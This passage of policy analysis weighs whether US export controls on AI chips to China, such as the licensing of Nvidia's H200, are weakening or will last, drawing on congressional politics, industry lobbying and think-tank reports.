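The best evidence that the controls have weakened is that Washington will now license the H200 for sale to China. The October 2022 rules were meant to keep the A100 and H100 out of China, and the H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory. A Chinese company can buy it if both governments agree. In absolute performance, the limit is now higher than it was in 2022.

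CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes an all-out Chinese effort to end dependence on foreign chip technology, and argues that restrictions alone can't meet that challenge. If the effort succeeds, American controls could stay in force for years but deny Chinese buyers very little. The Republic of Agora (2025) noted early that year that China's AI sector remained competitive despite the resources that successive administrations had put into the controls.

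The reversals also show how easily an administration can change course. Trump announced the H200 policy in a social media post, and the executive branch has made every loosening since 2025 without a vote in Congress. Firms with access to the president have a good chance of winning another loosening, though Beijing may again prevent them from profiting.

### The case for expecting durability

The limit has risen, but so has the performance of the best chip on the market. In 2022 the controls covered the most advanced processors that Nvidia made. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, which Washington has not licensed for China. Officials seem to have kept a gap between what American and Chinese buyers can get, though they have not kept a fixed limit.

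Morrison Foerster, whose clients include firms that have to comply with the rules, sees a clear though uneven long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022. Presidents from both parties have kept the licence requirement for the strongest chips and the machines used to make them. The reversals have affected only particular products or planned extensions.

Congress supports the controls on security grounds, so lost sales are a weak argument against them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* calls access to computing power a key factor in how fast AI advances, and treats limits on it as a matter of national security. A lawmaker who accepts that argument may regret a $10 billion loss without wanting to change the rule. If the defence bill passes with its chip measures intact, a president will also be unable to undo some of them without Congress.

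Chip firms' ability to afford the controls probably does more to keep lawmakers' support than to reduce the firms' opposition. Nvidia kept lobbying against the rules while its revenue doubled. But it could not point to closed factories or large layoffs, so a senator who voted for tighter controls had little reason to fear a backlash from voters.

A downturn would be a better test of both cases, but none has occurred since the AI boom began. The nearest example is the memory slump of early 2023, when Lam, Applied and KLA had warned of losses and Chinese orders were falling. BIS clarified some rules and granted exclusions, then extended the equipment controls to more countries that October. Chinese orders had rebounded by then, so the firms were no longer in much trouble. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia could no longer replace lost Chinese sales with sales elsewhere, and its argument for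 selling to China would be much stronger than it was in 2025.
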